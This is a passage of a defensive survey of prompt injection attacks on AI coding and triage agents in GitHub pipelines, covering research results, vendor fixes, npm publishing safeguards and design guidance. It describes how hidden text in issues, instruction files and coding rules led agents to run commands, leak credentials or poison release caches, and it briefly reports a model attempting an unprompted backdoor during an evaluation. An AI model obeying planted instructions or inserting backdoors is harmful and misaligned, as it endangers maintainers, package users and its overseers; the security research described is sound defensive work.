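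The Gemini results also depend on the researchers having switched to the pull_request_target trigger, which Google documents with a security warning. Without the switch, an outsider could not have stolen the Gemini key. The Claude and Codex reviewers kept the usual trigger, but a public project would probably have to change it for them too.

The results apply to the specific versions of the models and workflows that the researchers tested. They reported the flaws to the vendors and waited for the agreed period before releasing their attacks, so some of the attacks may no longer work. But the researchers tested only the attacks they thought of, and a real attacker may have better ones.

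### Coding editors on developers' machines

In an earlier study, *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried many more attacks through instruction files. They used a framework called AIShellJack to test two coding editors, Cursor and GitHub Copilot in VS Code. They hid 314 different attacks in coding rules, a type of instruction file that developers often download from public collections. Each attack was designed to make the editor's agent run an unauthorised command while reorganising code.

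When Cursor chose the model automatically, between 66.9 and 84.1 percent of the attacks worked, depending on the project. Attempts to gather information about the machine succeeded about 91 percent of the time, while attempts to send data out succeeded about 56 percent.

The researchers had turned on automatic approval, so the agents could run any command without asking. They argue that many developers work this way and that some attacks could succeed without automatic approval, but a developer who checked each command would have stopped at least some of the attacks. The researchers also counted an attack as successful even if the agent carried out only part of it. In a manual check, about 90 percent of the successes were complete, so including partial ones inflates the figures only slightly.

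The success rate of the attacks depended heavily on the editor. On one TypeScript project, 76.8 percent of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in Cursor, but only 41.1 percent did in Copilot. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 69.1 and 52.2 percent. Gemini was therefore more vulnerable than Claude in Cursor but less vulnerable in Copilot. This supports GitInject's finding that the harness, as well as the model, affects the outcome, although the researchers ran each attack only once.

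*How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026), the team's later summary, argues that such attacks expose a "fundamental architectural flaw" because they worked in every combination of editor and model. Such a flaw is a fair explanation of why no combination was immune. But changing the editor while keeping the same model nearly halved the success rate in one case, so a vendor can reduce the danger considerably without removing the flaw.

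Wording mattered more in a smaller test of 20 attacks than it did in GitInject. The number of successful attacks fell to one or none when the researchers removed the text that made the command look like a legitimate part of the job. GitInject's reworded attacks probably kept this kind of justification, which would explain why they all still worked.

AIShellJack's figures come from mid-2025 models and from files that a developer had chosen to install, so they are a poor guide to how a current model would treat a stranger's pull request. They are more relevant to a developer who downloads someone else's rules and lets the agent work unsupervised.

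### A public competition to mislead agents

A much larger test found success rates of only a few percent. The security company Gray Swan ran it as a competition with AI developers and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Participants planted text in material such as emails, web pages and code. An attempt succeeded if the agent did something harmful and, in nearly every scenario, also hid this from the user in its final reply.

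Attack success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Coding tasks had the lowest rate of the three task types, at 2.5 percent. The researchers suggest that these tasks may have resembled examples from the models' safety training.

These percentages are not directly comparable with those from GitInject or AIShellJack. The competition counted every failed attempt, including those by beginners, whereas GitInject repeated finished attacks. An attacker needs to succeed only once, and participants eventually beat even Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios. Successes rose fairly steadily as participants made more attempts.

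Unlike most real attackers, participants could also see the agent's conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. For this reason, Dziemian and colleagues describe their figures as an upper bound on what an attacker could achieve in a single turn. That description suits the average attempt, but a well-prepared attack on a badly configured agent can do far better. Khan's attack on a copy of Cline's triage agent succeeded every time, even though the agent ran on Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the competition. Khan had a public workflow file to study and did not have to hide anything in the agent's reply.

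The researchers later tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44 and 81 percent of the time, while attacks that had succeeded against the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. An attacker could therefore develop a method against a resistant model and expect it to work on many others. A model's general ability did not predict its resistance well, and the developer's training methods seemed to matter more.

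### What model makers report

AI developers publish results from their own prompt injection tests in system cards, the safety reports for new models. The results have improved during 2026, but they vary widely with the type of task. In early 2026, according to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a restricted coding test, but their success rate reached 78.6 percent in a test where the agent used a graphical interface.

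VentureBeat also questions how independent such tests are, because Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that evaluated the model. This is a good reason to give outside tests more weight, though it doesn't show that the results are wrong.

The digital agency Digital Applied (2026) quotes a result from Anthropic's June system card that is closer to a pipeline agent's work. In coding tests that allowed 200 attempts per scenario and adapted the attacks to the model, the attack success rate was 0.41 percent for Claude Fable 5 and 2.09 percent for the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic also says in the card that Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 but with fewer restrictions, had the best result so far on Gray Swan's outside benchmark.

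Opus 5 followed in July. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. The headline is too optimistic even for browsers, because a fixed set of scenarios cannot rule out untried attacks. In Gray Swan's more general test, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 percent of the time, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8.

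OpenAI found a similar gap between settings. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when an attack came directly through the chat, but failed more often when it came through tools or outside content. Triage agents face the second kind of attack, so the chat result is not much use to a maintainer.

The percentages for earlier Claude models do not automatically apply to the newest ones, which have to be tested separately. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the release of these models on 9 November, and Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prompt injection among the subjects of their system card. A test without failures also does not prove that a model is safe. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says of its alignment tests that an absence of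 observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

Most of the models tested in GitInject refused to follow hostile instructions that they read during a task, but obeyed those in a file that the harness had loaded as guidance. A benchmark that tests only the first route could give a model an excellent score and miss the more dangerous route. This is another reason for maintainers to be careful with scores for a model tested without its harness.

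Some newer tests include the harness. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says Gray Swan's competition now recurs, with rounds in June, July and August 2026. It also describes a separate three-week bug bounty, sponsored by several AI developers, that invites the public to attack agents in the harnesses their users run.

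## How vendors and platforms responded

Vendors fixed many of the disclosed flaws within days, often without telling users. The table compares the main cases in which outside text could mislead a pipeline agent. It shows the number of days from the private report to the first fix, and a dash marks details missing from the published accounts.

| Vendor and flaw | Time to first fix | Severity | Bounty | Public advisory | CVE |
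|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline, open triage agent | 39 days, after public disclosure | Low, for the later release | – | Yes, for the release | – |
| Google, PromptPwnd | Within 4 days | – | – | – | – |
| Anthropic, app bypass | 4 days | 7.8 | $3,800, plus $1,000 for further bypasses | – | – |
| Anthropic, file reader | 6 days | – | – | – | – |
| Anthropic, Comment and Control | – | 9.4 | $100 | None | None |
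| Google, Comment and Control | – | – | $1,337 | None | None |
| GitHub, Comment and Control | No specific fix | – | $500 | None | None |
| Google, ignored allowlist and trusted folder | 1 day to disable the workflow, 8 to release a fix | 10 | – | Yes | CVE-2026-12537 |
| Anthropic, leak through an approved website | – | 6.0 | – | Yes | CVE-2026-54316 |

Cline confirms the dates behind its 39-day interval. Most of the other intervals come only from the researchers, including the four days Daelman gives for Google and the six days Microsoft gives for Anthropic.

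A quick first fix did not always protect users. Cline acted within half an hour of Khan's article but left the stolen token working. Anthropic took four days to stop apps from starting its agent and about three months to deal with its unsafe example. The time to a first fix is therefore a better guide to how a company handles reports than to how long its users were exposed.

The rewards did not match the severity of the flaws. ThreatCluster's *AI vendors' response to security flaws* reports that Anthropic raised its severity score for Guan's finding from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10 and paid $100. RyotaK received $3,800, before a bonus, for flaws that Anthropic scored at 7.8. GitHub paid $500 for work that it said had "sparked some great internal discussions", according to SecurityWeek. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* calls Google's payment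 undisclosed, but Guan's own post, copied in ThreatCluster's *Comment and Control*, gives it as $1,337.

### Fixes that users never heard about

Pinning an action to one exact version protects a project from altered releases like Trivy's, but the project also misses security fixes until something prompts its maintainers to update the pin.

Users normally learn of a vulnerability from a public advisory or a CVE number, which scanning tools look for. The Next Web reports that Anthropic, Google and GitHub published neither for Comment and Control. In The Register's *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, Guan says that "some of the users are pinned to a vulnerable version" and may never find out that it is vulnerable.

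GitHub was more open about its own fix for pwn requests, announcing the change to its code-fetching component in June 2026 and extending it to older supported versions in July. The fix automatically reached only pipelines that follow a major version label. Socket explains that projects pinned to an exact version still had to upgrade. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) describes the fix more broadly, as reaching pipelines that had pinned an earlier release.

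Automatic update tools only partly fill the gap. Dependabot, GitHub's update tool, now waits three days before suggesting a new version, so that others have time to notice if it is malicious. It would presumably treat a security fix without an advisory like any other new version and delay it too.

Guan has criticised Anthropic more than once for silently fixing security flaws. *Even Claude agrees* (Lyons, 2026) reports Guan's complaint that the company had done this twice in five months with flaws in the Claude Code sandbox. One of them could have let anything inside the sandbox, including credentials and source code, reach any server on the internet.

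Other vendors' records look no better. *BadVibes*, a 2026 Black Hat conference presentation, counts command-injection flaws that researchers reported in coding agents. Two of the four in Claude Code received CVE numbers, but none of the ten across Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI and Kiro did. The count covers coding agents in general, not specifically those used in pipelines, and some of the flaws may not have warranted a CVE number.

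The vendors' replies to researchers suggest why the companies did not treat Comment and Control as an ordinary vulnerability. Anthropic said it had not designed its review action to withstand prompt injection, and GitHub called the Copilot leak a known limitation of its architecture. A CVE entry usually names the affected versions and the version that fixes the problem, so the format is a poor fit for a weakness that no release fixes.

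That reasoning is weak for Anthropic and Google, because both changed their products after Guan's report. Users of the older versions could have benefited from updating, even if the new versions were imperfect. The reasoning is stronger for OpenAI's issue labeller, because Codex users had nothing to install.

### Unsafe setting or unsafe product

Much of the disagreement is about agents that a project has opened to strangers. Anthropic holds that the maintainer has chosen a dangerous setting, and RyotaK notes that Anthropic's security page labels it "RISKY".

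Cline's conduct supports the vendors' position, since anyone could start its agent and Cline gave that agent far more tools than labelling required. Codex also supports it, since Daelman found that a user had to switch off two protections before Codex became vulnerable.

One argument against the vendors is that they sell these agents for tasks that require reading strangers' text, such as sorting bug reports on a public project. Anthropic's own example workflow included a note that triaging outsiders' issues required the open setting. The example therefore contradicted the warning on the security page, and maintainers in a hurry are more likely to copy the example than to read that page.

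Guan thinks changing a setting would not fix the underlying problem. In comments reported by SecurityWeek, Guan describes the injected text as "context that the agent is designed to process" and blames vendors for putting powerful tools and secrets in the same place as that text. Microsoft is more forgiving, writing that such products are "not necessarily careless" because most include prompts, filters and rules meant to stop agents from treating outsiders' text as instructions.

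A vendor can reasonably hold maintainers responsible for tools and permissions they add themselves, but blaming them is harder to justify when the vendor's own safeguard fails, as Anthropic's credential removal did in Microsoft's test.

A flaw can receive a public notice even when a user's mistake caused it. Two of the flaws that Wang and colleagues reported have CVE numbers, although both came from how individual projects had set up their workflows.

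### Safer defaults

After RyotaK's reports, Anthropic barred apps from starting its action by default, removed credentials from the programs that the agent starts, and made the action ignore text edited after the workflow begins. The last change matters because a maintainer who asks Claude to work on an issue approves only the text as it stands at that moment. But it does not protect against hostile text that was already there, perhaps in a comment that GitHub does not display.

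GitHub's changes affect every project on the platform, whichever agent it uses. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) describes the change most relevant to Cline. Since June, workflows that outsiders can trigger have had read-only access to the main branch's shared build cache, while scheduled releases and other trusted workflows can still write to it.

This restriction would probably have blocked the suspected route from Cline's triage agent to its nightly release, even if the agent had followed every instruction from the attacker. It has little effect on ordinary projects. A restricted workflow logs a warning and continues without saving its files, and a trusted workflow can save them instead.

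GitHub says the fix for pwn requests does not block workflows that start from a comment or that fetch outside code with some other command. Several of the workflows that hackerbot-claw attacked started from comments, so similar workflows may still be exposed.

In June, GitHub (2026) introduced rules that let organisations set their own limits on which people, apps and events may start a workflow. An administrator can let someone contribute code without letting them run the pipeline, or ban the riskiest trigger everywhere. These rules could have stopped an unknown app from starting Anthropic's agent, but only at organisations that had set them.

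GitHub is also testing a firewall that records runners' outbound connections. This could reveal a stolen key being sent to an unfamiliar server. It would be less useful against Comment and Control, which sent credentials out through GitHub itself.

### How GitHub Agentic Workflows separates reading from writing

GitHub Agentic Workflows gives the agent read-only access. To comment, apply labels or change code, the agent writes a structured request, and a separate job with write permission carries it out after the agent has finished. In an ordinary setup, the agent reads an issue and then makes these changes with its own permissions.

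The workflow's author decides in advance which kinds of change the second job will accept and how many. An agent allowed only to add one comment cannot edit the release workflow, even if an attacker has misled it, because the second job cannot carry out that request. Ordinary code enforces the limit, so it does not depend on the model recognising an attack.

GitHub keeps the AI provider's key away from the agent by routing the agent's requests through a separate program, which holds the key and adds it to each request before forwarding it. This is safer than removing secrets from some of the agent's tools, as Anthropic did, because the vendor does not have to think of every tool or file that might expose a secret.

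Microsoft, which owns GitHub, recommends this two-stage design to anyone building AI workflows. It is good advice, but the separation only limits the kinds of changes an agent can make. It doesn't ensure that the content is safe to publish, and GitLost succeeded through a permitted comment. The two stages must also be properly separate. In the OpenAI workflow they were not, because the first stage could leave instructions in a folder that the second stage used.

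### Short-lived credentials at npm

GitHub, which also owns npm, has been reducing the damage a stolen publish token can do there. Its *Strengthening npm security* (2025) set out shorter token lifetimes and a plan to revoke an older type of token in November 2025. The attack on Cline three months later still required only one working token.

Trusted publishing, which launched in July 2025, is meant to make such tokens unnecessary. A maintainer names the repository and workflow file allowed to release a package, and npm accepts GitHub's signed proof of the workflow's identity and issues a credential that expires within minutes.

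GitHub's launch announcement, *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025), said that under trusted publishing npm would accept releases only from the authorised workflow. That overstated the protection, because a package could still accept older tokens, as Cline's did.

Until September 2026, each npm package could have only one trusted publishing configuration. According to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026), maintainers sometimes kept a permanent token for releases that a single configuration could not cover. Cline may have kept a token for this reason, since its nightly and production releases shared one npm package, but it has not said so. A package can now have up to ten configurations.

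npm has also added staged publishing, in which the pipeline submits a release and a maintainer then approves it with two-factor authentication. Since September, maintainers can approve a release only after npm has scanned it for malware. According to npm's *Trusted publishers*, new configurations use staging by default, and maintainers have to choose to allow direct releases as well.

Staging is particularly useful for a pipeline with an AI agent because an attacker who takes over the workflow can submit a malicious release but cannot approve it. One developer quoted by InfoQ said, "The workflow never sees any keys that can publish independently." The protection depends on the maintainer reviewing the submitted release before approving it.

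Projects that cannot use trusted publishing can now create tokens that only submit releases for approval. GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) warns that these tokens can still change the labels that determine which version npm installs. A thief could not publish new code with one, but might be able to direct users to an older version with a known flaw. In January 2027, npm aims to end direct publishing with tokens that skip two-factor authentication.

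Another change protects people who install packages. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) says that npm will no longer run a dependency's installation scripts unless the user's project allows them. The unauthorised Cline release and the Nx malware both took effect on installation, so the new default would probably have stopped them on machines running npm v12. An attacker could still put malicious code in the program itself and wait for someone to run it.

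According to InfoQ, only moderate changes reach everyone automatically, while trusted and staged publishing remain optional and unevenly adopted. The new default for staging helps a little, but existing projects keep their old settings.

### The flaw in trusted publishing

In October 2026, the company Bloom Security showed that an attacker could misuse trusted publishing without stealing credentials. Zorz (2026) explains in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* that npm identified each authorised repository by its name. If the owner renamed, moved or deleted the repository, the name could become available. An attacker could then claim it, add a workflow file with the expected name and release new versions of the package.

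Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, with over 10 million downloads in total. It tested the full attack only on its own package, and does not know whether anyone used the flaw maliciously. A release made this way would carry a valid signed build record, and someone checking that record might see nothing wrong, because the attacker's repository would have the name npm checks for.

GitHub gives every repository a permanent number as well as a name, and it already included that number in the proof of identity it sent to npm, but npm did not check the number. In April, six weeks before Bloom reported the npm flaw, GitHub (2026) announced that it would add the permanent numbers to the part of the proof that cloud providers check, to stop a new owner of an old name from gaining access.

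GitHub confirmed the report within three days but did not announce a change until 2 October, 118 days after receiving it. That was three times as long as Cline took, although GitHub had at least acknowledged the problem. Bloom says that GitHub last replied on 8 July and that it did not answer six later messages, including a request for mediation.

Under the new rules, an unused trusted publishing configuration expires after 48 hours, and the first successful release ties the configuration to the repository's permanent identity. This leaves an attacker much less time to claim an abandoned name. Zorz notes that GitHub has not said whether it also tied older configurations to their original repositories, which matters most for packages that had already used trusted publishing.

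Bloom argues that AI agents make such flaws more dangerous because they install so much software. *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026) reports Bloom's estimate that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical computer and close to 350 on a developer's. Bloom also blocked a customer's agent from installing one of the exposed packages, which was vulnerable to takeover but not necessarily malicious.

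Even without this flaw, a short-lived credential proves only which pipeline made a release. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* describes a June 2026 attack in which someone used a maintainer's compromised account to add a counterfeit release workflow to Red Hat repositories. More than 30 npm packages shipped with credential-stealing malware, and all of them passed npm's checks. An attacker could do the same through an agent that has permission to change workflow files.

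### The Agents Rule of Two and official guidance

Meta proposed the Agents Rule of Two in October 2025 to limit the harm from prompt injection, which nobody can reliably prevent yet. Microsoft recommends a version for pipelines in which an agent can do at most two of three things: read untrusted input, access secrets or sensitive systems, and change or send something.

Under Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. Cline's triage agent had all three. A project could comply by letting only trusted people start the agent, keeping secrets out of its reach, or having it produce suggestions that only maintainers can see. Meta allows an agent to have all three properties if a person supervises it, for example by approving its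 actions.

Most ordinary triage agents break the rule, even when their repository token can only apply labels. An agent that reads strangers' issues and posts a reply already has two of the capabilities, and access to the key for its AI provider gives it the third. Keeping that key out of the agent's reach, as GitHub's design does, makes the rule much easier to follow.

An agent with only two of the capabilities can still cause trouble. One attempt on Datadog's agent aimed to relabel every open issue, which would have been a nuisance but would not have exposed any secrets. The rule can also fail to cover dangers that arise between workflows. In RyotaK's combined attack, a triage agent could edit text that a more powerful agent would later read, so maintainers need to assess both agents together.

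Microsoft also recommends giving each workflow its own key, setting alerts for unusual key use, and instructing the agent to treat everything it reads as untrusted. It describes those instructions as an additional layer that may block simple attacks. Daelman advises restricting which networks a GitHub token will work from, so that a thief cannot use it elsewhere.

Public bodies give similar advice in more general terms. The UK's NCSC advises designers to use ordinary code to limit what a system can do, and says a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. By that standard, a triage agent should not run where it could reach credentials that can publish a release.

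OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, ranks prompt injection first in its 2025 list of risks for applications built on language models. It recommends minimal permissions and human approval for high-risk actions. The list has a separate entry for "excessive agency", which covers agents, such as Cline's, that have more tools, permissions or independence than their task needs.

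In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, has concentrated on testing. In experiments published in January 2025, it found that repeating attacks 25 times raised their average success rate from 57 to 80 percent, and it advised evaluators to measure repeated attempts. This advice suits public repositories well, because a stranger can usually open as many issues as they like. A year later, the center asked the public for evidence on how to secure AI agents.

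## Recurring patterns and what they suggest for agents with broader authority

Most of the attacks on AI agents described so far combined text that an outsider could write, an agent that read it, and something valuable within the agent's reach. The table compares the main cases.

| Case | Who could write the text | What the agent could do | How the effect left | Which boundary failed | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
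| Cline | Any GitHub user, in an issue | Run commands and write to issues, but not change code | Probably through the build cache to a release workflow | Separation of triage from releases | Confirmed compromise; entry through the agent probable |
| datadog-agent | Any GitHub user, in an issue | Sort issues, with no sensitive secrets in reach | It did not | None | Observed attempt |
| ambient-code | Any GitHub user, in an instruction file | Read pull requests and comment | It did not | Control over who starts the agent; the model and tool limits held | Observed attempt |
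| Documentation fork seen by Microsoft | An outsider, in an issue | Read files and open pull requests | A proposed change with hidden code | The model's separation of its task from the text | Observed attempt |
| Nx | Attackers, through malware on the machine | Anything the developer could do | A public repository in the victim's account | Protection of the publish token | Confirmed compromise; the assistants' share unclear |
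| Trivy extension | Attackers, through a tampered release | Anything the developer could do | Unknown | Protection of the publish token | Confirmed compromise; misuse of assistants only an observed attempt |
| PromptPwnd, Google | Any GitHub user, in an issue | Edit issues, with credentials in reach | A public issue | Separation of secrets from the agent | Demonstration |
| Comment and Control | An outsider, in an issue or pull request | Comment or propose changes, with credentials in reach | Comments, logs and a pull request | Separation of secrets from the agent | Demonstration |
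| Gemini CLI on Draco | Any GitHub user, in an issue | Run any command, despite an allowlist | A public issue | The allowlist | Demonstration, on a live repository |
| Claude Code Action | Any GitHub user, through an app | Edit issues and obtain write access to code | A public issue | The check on who could start the agent | Demonstration |
| Codex labeller | Any GitHub user, in an issue | Run commands in a sandbox | Through the cache to a release, in theory | The sandbox, in a looser setting than OpenAI's | Demonstration |
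| GitLost | Any GitHub user, in an issue | Read private repositories and comment | A public comment | Separation of private code from public replies | Demonstration |
| GitInject, file attacks | An outsider, in an instruction file | Review code, with credentials in reach | A comment or a misleading review | Separation of the owner's guidance from outside text | Demonstration |

Researchers look for agents that strangers can reach, and they publish the attacks that work, so these cases are not a random sample. They are better evidence of how such attacks happen than of how often they happen.

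The attacks usually took effect through a channel the agent was supposed to use, such as a comment or a pull request. Wang and colleagues similarly found in their survey that an outsider could influence an operation on GitHub in 391 of the 496 exploitable workflows, but they recorded a connection to an outside server as an effect in only four. A firewall that blocks unfamiliar servers would therefore do little against most of these attacks.

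### Patterns that hold

The most common problem is an agent that anyone can start and that has more access than its job needs. An open trigger is much less dangerous without the excess access. Strangers could start both Datadog's triage agent and Cline's, and both used Anthropic's action, but Datadog's agent had nothing valuable to leak. Maintainers can also let strangers start an agent without meaning to. Of the ten actions that Wang and colleagues found in at least 100 workflows each, eight had no built-in control over who could start them.

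In other cases the harness presented an outsider's text as the owner's guidance. Seven of the models in the GitInject tests obeyed hostile instruction files. Researchers tried two attacks on each of those models, placing them both in an instruction file and in a pull request's description. In 10 of the 14 comparisons, the attack worked only from the file. Isbarov and colleagues argue that once the harness has loaded such a file, the model cannot distinguish it from one the owner wrote. That is slightly too strong, since Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 refused both attacks, presumably because of what the files asked for. But judging the request helps less when it is something an owner might plausibly want, such as a narrower review.

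This problem also affects folders outside a code repository. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) describes an instruction file that the company Forever Security found in a customer's downloads folder in October. The file contained instructions for a coding agent to install a known malicious package. Forever Security says it stopped the agent before any code ran, and that similar files misled Codex and Claude Code in its own tests. It could not determine how the file got there, and the attacker is unknown. David advises people never to start an agent in a folder they do not control.

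Small permissions can also add up to large ones. Cline's agent could not change the project's code, but it shared a cache with a workflow that could publish releases. In one of RyotaK's attacks, permission to edit issues was enough to influence a second, more powerful agent. Wang and colleagues found that in 254 of the 496 exploitable workflows, an outsider's text passed through more than five points before it could have an effect. A maintainer who reads one step at a time could easily miss such a path. Cline's is the only long chain here that an attacker probably completed, so there is less evidence for complete attacks.

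Some of these flaws spread through copied examples. The evidence is strong for GitHub's and Google's templates, because Wang and colleagues found many workflows that still matched them. It is weaker for Anthropic's open triage example, because RyotaK doesn't say how many projects inherited its setting.

Ambient-code is a counterexample. Sharma compared its workflow with Anthropic's documentation and found that its trigger, permissions and use of the outsider's files differed from the official examples. Sharma also says that every official example restricted who could start the agent, which conflicts with RyotaK's account of the triage example. Anthropic was revising its example around that time, which may explain the disagreement.

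An agent often gives attackers a new way to exploit an old weakness. Snyk describes the Cline attack as a combination of well-understood vulnerabilities, and Cline agrees that only the combination was new. Khan argues that the agent made entry easier, because attackers previously had to contribute code, compromise a maintainer or exploit the pipeline by conventional means.

Those conventional methods still worked well, as hackerbot-claw showed the same month. Fixing the old weakness therefore protects a project from both kinds of attacker. For example, GitHub's restriction on the shared build cache applies whether an intruder gets in through an agent or a badly written script.

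### Cases that do not fit

Some well-known incidents involved AI tools but did not depend on misleading a model. Hackerbot-claw succeeded only through ordinary workflow flaws. Plugin4Shell let a plugin's owner replace code that users thought they had pinned, and the flaw in npm's trusted publishing let a stranger claim an abandoned repository name.

*Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) describes another example, from around the start of November. An attacker published a malicious Claude Code extension in the marketplace for the Cursor code editor. The extension gathered information about the user's machine and tried to open a connection that would give the attacker remote access. This looks like ordinary malware that used an agent's name to attract developers.

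A model that refused every hostile instruction would not have prevented any of these incidents. Counting them as prompt injection makes prompt injection look more destructive than the record supports, and it could lead a maintainer to buy a better model when the project needs to check more carefully what it installs.

The Nx malware and the tampered Trivy extension are harder to classify because they tried to steer AI assistants only after the attackers' code was running on the developer's machine. Pillar Security, which calls the Trivy attack "promptware in its purest form", is right that plain language can replace some of the code an attacker would otherwise have to write. But its claim that the attack surface has "moved from binaries to language" goes too far, because the attackers still needed a stolen credential and an altered release before they could instruct an assistant.

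### The argument about broader authority

Most of the pipeline agents in these cases had modest jobs, such as sorting issues or reviewing changes. An agent with broader authority might merge code, deploy systems or act across an organisation. The argument for expecting more serious harm from such agents has three premises: agents with more authority can do more harm, agents are being given more authority, and nobody can guarantee that a model will resist hostile text.

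Trent similarly argues that people who treat coding agents as trusted co-pilots underestimate the risk, because the agents inherit the developer's privileges, load untrusted content and can act with "little or no human review". Cline drew a related lesson from its own compromise, writing that agents with broad tool access create new ways to attack a pipeline.

An agent can cause harm on its own initiative as well as when an outsider steers it. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports an attempt to insert a backdoor that no outsider had prompted, made during a British government evaluation. Limiting an agent's permissions helps with both problems, but training it to resist planted instructions helps only when somebody has planted them.

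### Does harm follow authority?

There is good evidence for this premise if authority includes everything the agent can reach. Cline's workflow file listed modest permissions, but the shared cache let the agent do far more than the file suggested. GitLost could leak private code because the agent had standing read access to every repository in the organisation, as Cross notes in *Prompt Injection Flaw Leaked Private Code via GitHub* (2026).

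GitLost is also the closest existing test of an agent that acts across an organisation. The closest test of an agent that can merge code is GitInject's attack on reviewers, in which a hostile file led Claude to overlook a security flaw. An agent with permission to merge could then have merged the flawed code without a person's approval.

The closest evidence on deployment agents is Pillar's attack on a copy of Google's triage workflow. Starting from an issue, Pillar reached an account that could edit most of a cloud project. Google had not meant its triage agent to have that power. An agent that deploys systems would have similar access as part of its job, so an attacker could skip several of the steps Pillar took.

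All three are demonstrations. None of the confirmed compromises involved a pipeline agent that its owners had authorised to merge, deploy or act across an organisation. An agent's authority determines only how much harm is possible. Cline's attacker, for example, did far less than the stolen token allowed.

### Is authority growing?

Agents are clearly becoming more common. Hamsen and colleagues reported in early 2026 that more than 10,000 public workflows used Claude Code Action, and the September count by Isbarov and colleagues was about three times as high. The size of the increase is uncertain because these counts depend heavily on how researchers search.

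Agents are also doing more on people's computers. Adebayo reports that the security company Bloom studied agents at dozens of organisations and found three on the average machine, with five or more on some developers' machines. Each agent installed between 0.3 and 1.2 packages a day, not counting their dependencies. Installing a package often means running a stranger's code, so the ability to do it is a significant power, even if it seems routine. The figures come from a vendor with an interest in the problem, and Adebayo's article is a contributed piece.

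Agents can become more numerous and more active without each one gaining broader permissions. Some pipeline agents have lost authority since the first attacks. Cline removed its triage agent, OpenAI replaced its issue labeller with a model that cannot run commands, and GitHub designed its Agentic Workflows so that the agent itself has read-only access.

Other work points towards more independence for agents. OpenAI recommends its Codex action for preparing releases, and Hamsen and colleagues refer to Datadog's own work on "fully autonomous" optimisation that relies on automatic verification. None of the figures above shows how many agents can merge or deploy without a person's approval. The premise is therefore better supported for developers' machines, where the support is strong, than for pipelines that strangers can reach.

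### Can anyone guarantee resistance?

The UK's NCSC says that no product removes the risk of prompt injection, and the test results don't contradict this. An agent on a public project also faces attackers who can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Anthropic estimated that an attacker has a 21.7 percent chance of succeeding against Claude Opus 4.6 within 100 attempts, or about 0.24 percent per attempt. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts would be about 91 percent. Hamsen and colleagues cite a much higher rate for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, a 58.4 percent chance within ten attempts.

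Real attempts are not independent, so this calculation is only a rough guide. GitInject's repeated runs gave consistent results, which suggests that repeating a failed attack unchanged may achieve little. But an attacker can learn from each refusal and change the approach. Maintainers may also notice the strange issues long before an attacker has filed a thousand of them.

### Newer models resist more

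One could reply that models are improving. Hamsen and colleagues advise maintainers to use recent models for this reason, and the tests generally support that advice.

The improvement is not automatic, however. The most capable Google model tested in GitInject obeyed both hostile files, and Isbarov and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, BIPIA, in which more capable models were more susceptible to planted instructions.

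Making an agent harder to mislead lowers the chance that an attack succeeds but does not reduce the harm if one does. Suppose a new model is ten times harder to mislead, and its owner responds by letting it deploy software instead of labelling issues. The expected harm could still rise, because a bad deployment may do far more than ten times as much harm as a wrong label. An owner who keeps the agent's job the same gets the full reduction in risk from the better model.

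### Confirmed damage is small

Cline says its compromise had little effect on users because the payload was harmless, the exposure was short and only the command-line program was affected. This is also the only confirmed compromise in the table in which a stranger's text probably steered a pipeline agent. Researchers have found many exposed workflows, so having only one such case, with reportedly low impact, is good evidence against claims that these agents already cause widespread damage.

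The record so far is weaker evidence about agents with broader authority. The harm at Cline was small largely because the attacker chose a harmless payload, and Cline treats the theft of its publishing credentials as serious. Most of the other agents could not have published a release even if they had obeyed every instruction, so we can infer little from their record about agents that can. Some successful attacks have probably also gone unnoticed, especially those that only read data or influenced a review.

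### Limits outside the model

Hamsen and colleagues make the best case that ordinary security controls can contain the problem. When hackerbot-claw ran code in one of Datadog's workflows, the company's organisation-wide rules limited the damage. That workflow did not use an AI agent, but the same rules would have constrained an agent that had been misled.

Their recommended design for a labelling agent applies such limits strictly. The model reads a pull request's title and writes one of three categories. Ordinary code rejects any other answer, and only the final step, which applies the label, receives the GitHub token. An outsider who completely controlled the model's answer could only choose the wrong category.

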